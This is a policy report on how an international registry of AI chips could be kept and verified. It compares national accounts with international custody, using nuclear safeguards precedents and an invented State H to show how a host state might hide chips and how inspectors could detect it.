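# Who Keeps the AI Chip Registry: National Accounts, International Custody and the Risk of Capture by the Host State

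## What an AI chip registry records and who could control it

An AI chip registry is a list of the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies and governments train and run AI models. It has an entry for each chip that the rules cover, and its keeper records when a chip moves, changes hands or goes out of use. Researchers who propose international limits on AI development tend to rely on such a registry, because a limit on computing is hard to enforce without knowing how much computing each state has. However, much of that information would come from the states that the limits bind.

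### Why an agreement would count chips

A treaty could in principle limit something other than chips, such as the abilities of AI models or the data that goes into them, but outsiders can hardly check either. Current techniques for looking inside a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) cannot reliably verify its workings for another party, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. They expect outsiders to be able to verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has and roughly where it is.

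Proponents give five reasons for governing AI through computing power. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips take up space and draw power, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can stop chips at a border, whereas anyone can copy a dataset. Inspectors can measure computing power in plain units such as operations per second. The industry is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

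That last advantage may be temporary. China is building its own chip industry, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed that effort for weak Chinese orders of Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. Even so, when a state makes its own chips, no foreign seller has a record of them. The UN board also concedes that developers can rent capacity in another country, so a registry that covers only some states has a gap from the start.

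Proposals measure chips in H100-equivalents because a plain count would ignore differences in speed. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

### What one entry holds

Each registry entry identifies the chip, normally by the manufacturer's serial number, and gives its type, its owner and its location, ideally down to the room and rack. An entry that covers a server or a shipment also gives the quantity of chips. The registry records transfers, meaning each sale, lease or move, with the date and the parties involved. It also records the chip's destruction, which permanently removes it from the registry's count.

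Other papers can support most of these fields. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what a company should hand over before inspectors visit a data centre that holds exported chips: the export licence, a statement of intended use, an inventory list with serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, and the shipping and receipt logs. The paper adds that inspectors can confirm the right chips are in a building only if they already have a record of which chips should be there.

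The United States, which controls the export of advanced chips, only partly has such a record. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces those controls, can see the quantities and buyers in licence applications and export filings. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, these add up shipments over time and do not show what stands in a given building today. Only one class of approved foreign data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A registry has to show the present stock, and the arithmetic is short:

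chips now = opening inventory + imports + home production − exports − chips destroyed

The opening inventory is the first formal declaration of the chips a state or operator holds on the day the registry starts. Errors in it carry over into every later balance. If a state omits chips from the inventory and never moves them across a border, its accounts will still balance every year.

A matching serial number also doesn't prove that the registered chips are present. US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment that three men with ties to Super Micro, an American server maker, conspired to smuggle chips to China and replaced the missing machines with replica servers that did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Anyone who compared the stickers with a list would have found a match. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment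 runs. Some chips can also prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key in the hardware, a procedure called attestation.

### Who writes, who holds and who checks

Keeping a chip registry involves three jobs, which discussions of "national" and "international" registries often conflate. Whoever writes the entries decides what the registry includes. Whoever holds the master copy, the version that counts when copies differ, can alter or delete old entries. Inspectors visit data centres to compare the entries with the chips. One body can do all three jobs, or three bodies can share them. When a chip leaves the United States, the exporter files the shipment details, federal agencies hold the filing, and BIS officers may inspect later. Avellar and Grunewald would like independent auditors to do some of the inspections, though the government has no scheme yet for accrediting them.

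Two arrangements recur in proposals for international registries. Under national accounting, a state authority keeps the accounts and an international inspectorate checks them. Nuclear safeguards work this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material and inspectors verify those accounts. Under direct international custody, the international body receives entries directly from data centre operators and holds the master record.

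| Job | National accounting | Direct international custody |
|---|---|---|
| Writing entries | Operators report to a state authority, which draws up the accounts | Operators report to the international body |
| Holding the master copy | The state authority | The international body |
| Checking against the chips | An international inspectorate | The international body's own inspectors |

The UN board's brief describes a scheme in which developers would notify "their host government or a designated international body" before a large training run. It treats the two as interchangeable, and they nearly are when the host state is honest.

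The table shows that international custody only partly constrains a dishonest state. It takes the state authority out of the reporting chain, so no ministry can quietly rewrite last year's figures. But the operator still writes the entries and is still on the state's territory, subject to its laws. Under both national and international custody, inspectors need the state's permission to reach the operator's building.

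### Why the host state is an unusual adversary

The host state is the state where the registered chips are located. Export enforcement mostly deals with opponents weaker than a state, such as smugglers, front companies and resellers that don't check their buyers. Avellar and Grunewald expect checks on export papers, used alone, to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication, since people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. They also warn that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to the company's records and perhaps its premises. A host government that is itself cheating can withhold that cooperation.

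The host state's ordinary powers cover almost every point at which evidence about a chip arises. Its customs service records imports, and its regulator licenses data centres and collects their reports. The police can question an employee who talks to inspectors, or close the road to a site. Consulates issue the inspectors' visas, and the interior ministry can cancel them. The state may own the data centre operators, and those it does not own still need its permits and electricity. The UN board lists legal protection for whistleblowers among four ways to verify what AI developers do, but in a host state that protection depends on the state's own courts.

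The larger danger is that a company and the host state cheat together. When a company cheats alone, its books will sooner or later disagree with customs or tax records, which exposes the cheating. The state can make all these records agree, so an inspector learns very little from finding that they match. The later discussion therefore emphasizes independent records, meaning evidence about the same chips that the host state did not write and cannot change.

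In this report, host-state capture means that the state uses these powers to make the registry show what the state wants. The three ways to do this are falsifying the records, corrupting or directing the officials who keep and check them, and restricting inspectors' access to sites and data.

Much of this would be moot if hardware built into chips could monitor and enforce compliance. The UN board reports that experts disagree widely on whether hardware can do that between rival states, with optimists saying it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars and pessimists saying it is impossible. Until this is settled, an agreement has to rely on records and on people who check them.

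### An invented case: State H

The rest of the discussion uses one example, an imaginary State H. It has 300,000 H100-class chips, 240,000 imported and 60,000 made at home. When it joins an agreement, it declares 280,000 and hides the other 20,000.

The hidden chips are under 7% of the total, but together they can perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second at full speed. Over 100 days that makes about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, and a training run at a third of full speed would still use nearly 6 × 10^25. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

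Every entry in State H's declaration is true. Inspectors could visit all 280,000 declared chips, read each serial number, test each machine and find no fault, because the fraud is that State H left 20,000 chips out. If State H had instead declared all 300,000 while keeping 20,000 of them somewhere else, inspectors who picked 100 entries at random and asked to see the chips would miss the fraud only about once in a thousand attempts. Sampling a declaration can quickly expose false entries, but it cannot detect chips that were never declared. Baker finds the same weakness in the older form of nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

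It also matters whether the 20,000 chips State H leaves out were imported or made domestically. If they were imported, foreign sellers and their governments have shipping records for 240,000 chips, and anyone who compares those records with the 220,000 that State H declares can find the gap. State H would then have to claim that the missing chips broke or were re-exported. If the chips came from its own factories, no outsider has sales records to check the declaration against.

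### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

No organization appears to have ever run an international registry of AI chips. There are proposals, including a draft treaty with a 90-day deadline for registering chips, but Avellar and Grunewald wrote in late summer 2026 only that international AI agreements "may become necessary". Evidence on how host states would treat a registry therefore has to come from fields where states already report on themselves to outsiders, above all nuclear safeguards.

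The nearest thing to a chip registry in national law is an American bill, the Chip Security Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop buyers from diverting them to countries such as China. The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reported that on that day Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that defence bill every year for half a century. Even so, the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass at no more than 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*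 (2026).

How useful the resulting records are will depend on the details. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move chips away before the auditors arrive. The objection seems right, and it is stronger in a country like State H, where auditors would need visas from the government to enter. Location tracking avoids the visa problem. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November the company said it would require cloud customers outside the United States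 that specialise in renting out AI chips to install software that can locate processors for US government audits.

Either way, the result would be an American record, held in the United States, of chips from American suppliers. It could provide an independent count of much of State H's 240,000 imported chips. It would not cover the 60,000 chips that State H made itself, and other countries would have to trust Washington's figures on the imports.

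Talks between the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have not reached the subject of counting chips. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to parallel statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was still not operating days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to the American state broadcaster VOA (2026), which cited Reuters.

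Bessent said after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and does not mention chips. Trump told reporters that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

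On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still undecided.

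## National accounts checked by an international inspectorate

Nuclear safeguards have run on national accounts for about fifty years, so they are the obvious model for a chip registry that states would keep themselves. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. These states promise never to make such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, check their nuclear material. The agency bases its agreements with all of them on a single negotiated template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

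### From the plant's books to the agency's inventory

The template first requires the state to set up a system to account for and control its nuclear material. According to IAEA guidelines for states, this system includes laws, an authority that applies them and working procedures. The state then divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". In each area, staff must be able to determine how much material enters, leaves and is present at a stocktake.

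A chip registry could treat each data centre as one such area, or each hall in a very large one, with a log of everything that crosses the loading dock. State H would first need a law requiring every owner of covered chips, whether a cloud company, a university or a reseller, to report them, and an office with the power to punish those who don't.

The template also specifies where the accounts begin. Mining and ore processing are excluded, and the full rules apply once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A chip registry also needs a starting point. If chips were registered only on arrival at a data centre, State H could send chips from its own factory to an unlisted building without making a false entry. Registering finished processors at the plant that packages and tests them would prevent this, at least at the plants that inspectors know about.

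Each facility must also keep two kinds of records for at least five years. Accounting records show every change in the stock, every stocktake and every correction. Operating records hold the data behind those figures, such as instrument calibrations and the steps staff took to trace a loss. In a data centre, the accounting records would list serial numbers and rack positions, while the operating records would include repair tickets, network logs and power readings. The operating records may be more useful for detecting cheating, because someone who reported 5,000 nonexistent idle chips would also have to fake their power use.

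The state uses these records to prepare its reports to the agency. The initial report, the opening inventory, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, the state must report any change in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, so the report of a transfer on 1 March might reach Vienna on 30 April. That is slow for chips, since PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 6,000 chips and two months to train, according to Baker. Operators should notify a chip registry of transfers within days, which they could easily do because the entries are serial numbers instead of laboratory measurements.

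At intervals the facility also takes a physical inventory, meaning that staff measure or count what is actually there. The state then sends a material balance report, which compares that result with the books. If State H used the same form for its declared chips, an invented first year might look like this:

| Entry in the balance report | Chips |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 280,000 |
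| Imports, as the sellers reported them | + 30,000 |
| Home production | + 10,000 |
| Exports | − 4,000 |
| Scrapped | − 6,000 |
| Ending book inventory | 310,000 |
| Difference between sellers' and buyers' counts | − 50 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 309,950 |
| Ending physical inventory | 309,800 |
| Unaccounted for | 150 |

The 6,000 chips reported as scrapped deserve at least as much attention as the 150 missing chips, which inspectors would ask about anyway. If State H had scrapped only 1,000 and moved the other 5,000 to a hidden site, its report would be the same.

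The agency uses these reports to build its own inventory of all the nuclear material in the state. It updates the inventory from later reports and its inspections, and sends the state a statement of the book figures twice a year. Any correction must identify the entry it changes. The state authority still keeps the accounts, but because the agency holds a second set, it would notice if a ministry altered old entries. This protects entries only from the day the state first reports them, so an entry that was false when reported is false in both sets.

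The last step is inspection. Inspectors first check the initial report. On later routine visits, they compare the state's reports with the facility's records, and the records with the material. They may take independent measurements, test the facility's instruments, collect duplicate samples and, where the state has agreed, attach seals or install their own equipment. An inspector of chips would choose serial numbers from the registry and test those processors, by attestation where the hardware allows it. The inspector would need to bring the list and the test equipment, because the host could otherwise supply a list that matched whatever chips were in the room.

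### Why the agency builds on the state's work

One reason the agency relies on national accounts is money. Baker puts its verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, which covered some 700 facilities. In 2019 and 2020 it made about 2,900 field inspections a year. A full stocktake at a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks, even though the plant's own staff have already listed and labelled the material. Under the template, the agency must therefore make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating it. According to IAEA guidance for states, working with the state also makes safeguards cheaper and disturbs nuclear plants less.

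Inspecting chips might not cost more. Baker, writing in 2023, cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide and presumes that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips at the time. Data centre construction has boomed since then, so the lower end of his range is less reassuring, but a number of this order still looks manageable for an agency of the IAEA's size.

Sovereignty also limits what an inspectorate can do by itself. In the early years of safeguards, states would have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty", according to an IAEA history that Baker quotes. Under the resulting compromise in the template, routine inspectors go to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. The state may send an escort and may object to a particular inspector. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with the most sensitive material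 and a week's notice elsewhere. The agency may make some routine visits without notice, but where practicable it must tell the state in advance the general periods in which to expect them.

Governments would probably be at least as protective of their data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses. If so, a state would be very unlikely to let foreign officials run its registry from inside its data centres, but it might let them check a registry run by its own officials.

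The third reason is legal. A safeguards agreement binds the government that signs it but not the company that runs a reactor, so the agency can't fine the company, withdraw its licence or search its offices. Inspectors aren't even allowed to direct a plant's staff to carry out an operation; they have to ask the operator to do it. The state can do all of these things, and the IAEA Bulletin lists responsibility, authority and sanctions among the matters that a state's accounting regulations may cover. In the European Union, a regional body called Euratom has some of these powers. The difference in power between the state and the inspectorate would be greater with chips, because a registry has to reach resellers and small cloud firms that have never dealt with an international inspector, and only domestic law can make a reseller in State H report a sale.

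### How far the agency may trust the state's figures

Under the template, the agency must verify the "findings of the State's system", and its checks must include its own measurements and observations. It then states how much material is unaccounted for in each balance area and how accurate that figure is. If the agency can't verify that nothing has gone missing, its board may report the state to the UN Security Council without first proving a theft. In practice, Baker writes, the agency doesn't report every anomaly or refusal, and appears to save this step for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

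How often inspectors come depends partly on how well the state keeps its accounts. The template sets ceilings on routine inspection and lists what the agency should consider when deciding how much to inspect within them, including how promptly the state reports, whether its figures agree with the agency's measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and how far the facilities' operators are independent of the state's accounting system. A state with a good system can expect lighter inspection, which gives it a reason to build one.

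This bargain is a problem for chips because a state's accounting system is not designed to catch the state itself. According to the IAEA Bulletin, an IAEA advisory group that met in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that such a system is directed against diversion "by operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction", such as theft by a plant manager or a gang. A government that wants to divert material itself can easily run an excellent accounting system, and has good reason to. State H's reports would arrive on time and agree with each other, and its declared chips would be where it said they were. By the template's criteria, it would have earned fewer inspections.

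When a country's accounts are good, it seems better for inspectors to cut back only on looking for clerical errors and company fraud. They should keep the checks aimed at the government (random selection of chips, use of their own test equipment, comparison with foreign sellers' records) at full strength, however tidy the ministry's reports are.

A second form of relief would transfer even less well to chips. Once the agency has concluded that a state has no secret nuclear sites, it relaxes its checks at the declared ones because, as Baker explains, diverted uranium is much less dangerous in a country that has nowhere to process it. But diverted chips need no processing and work in any building with enough power, cooling and network equipment. A finding that State H has no secret data centre today is therefore little evidence of what it could do with 10,000 missing chips next month.

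### Counting chips and measuring uranium

Much nuclear material comes as powder, liquid or gas, which staff have to weigh and sample, and every measurement has an error. A hypothetical plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could have books that were off by 80 kg with nobody cheating. The agency's "significant quantity", its estimate of what someone would need to make one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium, and critics think that is too high. Material unaccounted for is a normal result in such a plant, and the inspectors have to judge whether the amount is too large to be an accident.

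Chips can be counted individually, so a chip registry has no measurement error, and the number unaccounted for should in principle be zero. The nuclear template treats countable material as easier to check. It allows up to 50 person-days of routine inspection a year for a reactor or a sealed store, where the material is mostly in fuel assemblies or closed containers. For other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit is at least 450 person-days.

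A chip also keeps its serial number from manufacture to disposal, whereas nobody can separate two batches of uranium once a plant has blended them. A seller in Taiwan and a buyer in State H can therefore compare their lists number by number. The IAEA uses the serial numbers of fuel assemblies in the same way.

Because chips are countable, inspectors can check a very large stock by sampling. Baker gives a formula for the number of items they have to examine, adapted from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit:

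n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of declared items, M the number that would have to be missing for a serious violation, p the desired chance of catching at least one, and F the number of times a year inspectors repeat the sampling. Suppose 10,000 of State H's 280,000 declared chips were missing. Inspectors would have to ask for 64 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of catching at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 were missing, they would have to ask for 644. For a world stock of 2.5 billion chips, Baker calculated that inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year, depending on whether a violation took 100,000 chips or 10,000. He estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year in stocktakes, besides checking 25,000 seals.

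The 64 chips might be in 40 buildings, so travel would cost more than the checks. The inspectors also need to reach those buildings at nearly the same time, or State H could move chips from one site to cover a gap at the next. Nuclear inspections partly address this problem by requiring some plants to log certain deliveries as they arrive and then hold the material for a fixed time, so that a randomly timed visit can find it. Baker suggests a minimum holding period for chips too, since a data centre could otherwise always claim to have just shipped the ones that inspectors asked for.

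Chips are also harder to track than uranium, partly because they lack a physical trace. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth years later and link to the process that produced them. Baker finds no obvious equivalent in AI. If State H removes its hidden servers from a warehouse, an inspector who arrives the next day may find suspicious cooling pipes and heavy cables, but nothing that shows what the servers computed or who owned them.

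Hidden chips are also hard to find because they take up little space. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia sells a rack-sized machine that holds 72 AI processors. At that density, State H's 20,000 hidden chips would fill about 280 racks. H100s are usually packed less densely, but 20,000 of them would still fit in an ordinary industrial building. State H could also split them among several sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If that assumption proves wrong, the inspectors' job becomes much easier.

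For the accounts, the most important difference between chips and uranium may be that a state can use a chip and put it back. Uranium that goes into a bomb never returns to the store, so a yearly stocktake will eventually reveal the loss. State H could take 10,000 declared chips the week after a stocktake, train a forbidden model for three months and return them, and the next count would find none missing. The IAEA sets its inspection intervals at one, three or twelve months, according to how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. For chips, any interval longer than a training run would give a state time to use them and return them before the next count.

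Nuclear safeguards address this problem through continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence about an item since it was last verified. The IAEA maintains it with seals and cameras, which let inspectors rely on an old count. Seals are awkward to use in data centres because chips fail often and operators want to replace them quickly. Harack and colleagues point out that each repair puts the verification at risk unless an inspector watches, and they don't yet know how much that would reduce efficiency. Most power reactors open for refuelling only once every year or two, and inspectors can attend.

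Chips have some advantages over nuclear material in the longer run, because their supply chain is much more concentrated than uranium's and they go out of date. Baker suggests that inspectors could have states store retired chips until they are obsolete, instead of watching every one be destroyed, whereas plutonium would have to be stored for many thousands of years.

### What fifty years of inspections have caught

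Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under these agreements, though dozens of states have nuclear facilities. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never did. South Korea and Yugoslavia reportedly diverted tiny amounts. Baker relies on a wide range of published sources, which is reasonable evidence, though they would not record a diversion that nobody discovered. He argues that few undiscovered diversions are likely, since states that succeed in building a bomb usually want others to know, and new governments sometimes expose their predecessors' programmes.

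The reason for this clean record is less clear. Inspections may deter diversion, or states may simply have found it easier to cheat elsewhere. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons while under these agreements, and the older safeguards missed secret sites in each country. The two explanations are compatible, because a state has more reason to build a secret plant when inspectors are watching its declared ones. But secret enrichment plants were expensive, since they take years to build and need specialised equipment, much of it from abroad. A hidden data centre needs chips and a large power supply. Good inspections at declared data centres could therefore push a cheating state towards a hidden site at much lower cost than in the nuclear case, so the clean nuclear record probably overstates how much such inspections would achieve.

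The agency relied heavily on outside information to find secret sites. Baker counts four states where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and its ordinary procedures did not start the inquiry in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it started looking mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies, although in North Korea its own measurements had also contradicted the state's first declaration. In Iraq, the Security Council had given inspectors extraordinary powers after the Gulf War.

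These four cases are a small sample, and their details are messy. The Syrian tip came only after Israel bombed the reactor. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with exposing Iran's first two secret sites, though some analysts argue that American intelligence had told the agency earlier. Almost all the cases come from states that had only the basic agreement. After Iraq, the agency negotiated a stronger supplement, the Additional Protocol, under which states declare more and inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. No state is known to have built a secret fuel plant while under the protocol, so inspectors' ability to use it to find one is nearly untested.

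An inspectorate for chips would need similar help from outside. Baker suggests satellite images, monitoring of who buys data centre equipment, and human sources. The inspectorate would also need the right to act on a tip. Under the basic nuclear agreement, the agency may ask for a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it does so very rarely, usually only when it has credible evidence of a violation. If a chip agreement copied the 1972 template without the later protocol, inspectors would likewise have great difficulty getting into the warehouse in State H, even if someone sent them the address.

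Inspectors should also be careful about what they certify. Where a state has only the basic agreement, the IAEA does not conclude that the state has no undeclared facilities. In 2021 it was still evaluating that question for 60 of the 132 states that also had the protocol in force. A yearly statement on State H could likewise cover only its declared chips.

### South Korea, 1982 to 2004

South Korea's case shows what national accounts can miss, even in a country that was not a pariah and eventually cooperated. Its safeguards agreement dates from 1975, and its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) is the main source on the case. In August 2004, along with its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute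 (KAERI) had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000. They had started with 3.5 kg of uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to about 10% on average, with a peak of 77%.

KAERI didn't tell the Ministry of Science and Technology about the experiment until late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The ministry could not have reported an experiment it didn't know about, but the state had still broken its agreement. South Korea said the uranium metal came from a stock of about 154 kg that its laboratories had made in the 1980s, using uranium from imported phosphate ore. The agency had never received a report of that metal. Inspectors could not confirm how much South Korea had made, because the laboratories no longer existed by the time they asked. The national accounts showed no discrepancy because the metal had never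 been entered in them.

The plutonium case is more troubling, since it involved a reactor under safeguards and a fuel assembly listed in the accounts. In 1981 scientists in Seoul irradiated a small assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium for 82 days, which South Korea reported. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the assembly and tried to separate the plutonium, but South Korea did not report this. Its inventory list of 31 May 1982 still placed the assembly in the reactor core. In September 1983 it wrote the assembly off as a discarded item that had never been irradiated.

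The agency found the first evidence of the experiment in November 1997, when samples from the reactor's hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material, contained two specks of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The method was fairly new and the agency treated the result with caution. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any separation work. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004. Its officials said that no operating records of the experiment remained. The template's five-year rule would have allowed a facility to discard them a decade before the agency found the first particles.

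The quantities were tiny. South Korea put the plutonium in the assembly at 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, so the case doesn't show that a bomb's worth of material could have gone undetected. The IAEA found no indication that the experiments had continued, but it called the nature of the work and the failure to report it a matter of serious concern. The Board of Governors concluded its discussion of the case on 26 November (IAEA, 2004).

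South Korea maintained that its scientists had done all this without the government's knowledge or authorisation. If so, the scientists were acting on their own inside the country, which is the kind of activity the Tokyo group thought a national system should catch, and South Korea's system missed it for over two decades. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because the government had twice refused the agency's requests to visit KAERI's laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but allowed no samples, and it still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The report left open who had known what. An inspector reading the accounts could not have told whether scientists had deceived the ministry or the ministry had deceived the agency, because the entries would have been the same either way.

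A government laboratory in State H could do the same with chips, reporting 2,000 processors as failed while running them on a secret project. The ministry would copy the figure into its report, the agency would copy it into its inventory, and both sets of accounts would balance. Unlike nuclear material, the chips would leave no particles for inspectors to find fifteen years later. Inspectors would therefore have to see at least a random sample of failed chips before they leave the building and check their serial numbers against the scrap list. Operators should also keep their records much longer than five years, since the South Korean inquiry had to reach back more than twenty.

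The agency learned of another South Korean experiment, a small chemical enrichment test from 1979 to 1981, only after it asked about information in open sources. The same method should work for chips. AI researchers often publish how many processors they used and for how long, as Google did for PaLM, and an inspectorate could compare those figures with the laboratories' registry entries.

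## How a state can falsify its own records, and what gives it away

A state can hide chips and still keep books that balance. Opening inventory plus imports and domestic production, minus exports and scrapped chips, must equal the current stock, but a ministry that supplies all of these figures can always make them agree. If State H underreports its current stock by 20,000 chips, it only has to understate additions, overstate removals, or both, by 20,000 in total. Checking the arithmetic can therefore expose the ministry only if someone outside the state supplies at least one of the figures.

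The opening inventory is the same sum taken over all the years before the registry. Suppose, for simplicity, that State H has never exported a chip and that none of its chips has ever broken. The table shows its true position on the first day and three false histories, each of which would justify a declaration of 280,000.

| | True history | Imports understated | Home production understated | Breakages invented |
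|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 240,000 | 220,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Made at home | 60,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Broken and scrapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Stock on the first day | 300,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |

All four columns add up, so an inspector with only State H's papers could not tell which was true. But foreigners have their own records of some of these figures, so the safest lie for State H is one that contradicts none of those records.

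### Chips left out at the start

Leaving chips out of the opening inventory is probably the most attractive fraud, because State H has to lie only once and every later report can be true. If the 20,000 chips were imported, the sellers' records would reveal the omission. If those records included serial numbers, the inspectorate could identify each missing chip, and State H would have to produce it, prove that it broke or name the buyer.

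The sellers' side of the account takes work to assemble because chips are sold through many channels. Avellar and Grunewald write that some customers buy from the chip designer, some from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, and others through a few large distributors and many scattered small resellers. Nvidia's own records may therefore end with a server builder in another country. Carriers' waybills and container tracking hold some of the missing evidence, and warehouses' receiving logs hold more. A forger in State H can alter State H's copy of a waybill but not the copy in a foreign airline's computer, so inspectors should get their copy from the airline.

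They should also ask soon, because sellers could lawfully start discarding the oldest records in late 2027. American export rules require exporters to keep records for five years, and the first H100s shipped in late 2022.

Smuggling weakens this comparison because the sellers' records show smuggled chips as sold to somewhere else. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, though with significant uncertainty. If State H had smuggled in its 20,000 undeclared chips through a neighbour, the sellers' figure for State H would be 220,000, matching its declaration. The neighbour would have 20,000 chips on its account that it couldn't show to inspectors. An international registry could notice that if the neighbour had joined, but it would learn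 only that the chips had gone missing there.

### Receipts that never reach the books

Once the registry is running, an unreported import is easier to catch than an omission from the opening inventory. If the seller's country reports that 5,000 chips left for State H and State H reports no arrival, a computer can flag the unmatched transfer after a few weeks. State H can avoid this only if the seller or the seller's government also omits the shipment.

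Chips made at home have no foreign seller, so someone has to watch the factory or its suppliers. Baker considers three ways a state could hide production. It might declare its chip-making machines but understate their output, in which case inspectors could put instruments on the machines or their power supply and monitor everything that leaves the factory. It might install undeclared machines in a declared factory, which inspectors could look for by comparing the building with its plans. Or it might build a secret factory, which satellites or a tip might reveal. In all three cases Baker would also track purchases of materials or machines. This check seems the most useful against State H because some of those records are abroad.

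Purchases of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, are a good check on how many chips a state declares. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how inspectors could enforce AI treaties, reports that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce this memory. An H100 uses five working stacks of it. If State H made 60,000 H100s and declared 40,000, it would have bought 300,000 stacks but declared chips that needed only 200,000. It could say that the other 100,000 were spoiled in assembly or were still in a warehouse. Any factory spoils some stacks and stores others, but a third of all purchases is a lot to explain, and inspectors could ask to see the warehouse. This check fails if State H makes its own memory, and Huawei of China said in 2025 that it would start using memory of its own design.

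Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because the plant would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, inspectors can concentrate on factories they know about. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether a state would let foreigners count chips at the factory gate.

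### Chips that leave only on paper

State H could also declare all 300,000 chips and later pretend that 20,000 had left the country. If it reported selling them to State J, State J would be expected to report their arrival, so the claim could survive only if State J lied as well or had never joined the registry. The registry could guard against this by keeping an exported chip on the seller's account until the buyer's country confirms that it has arrived and lets inspectors see it.

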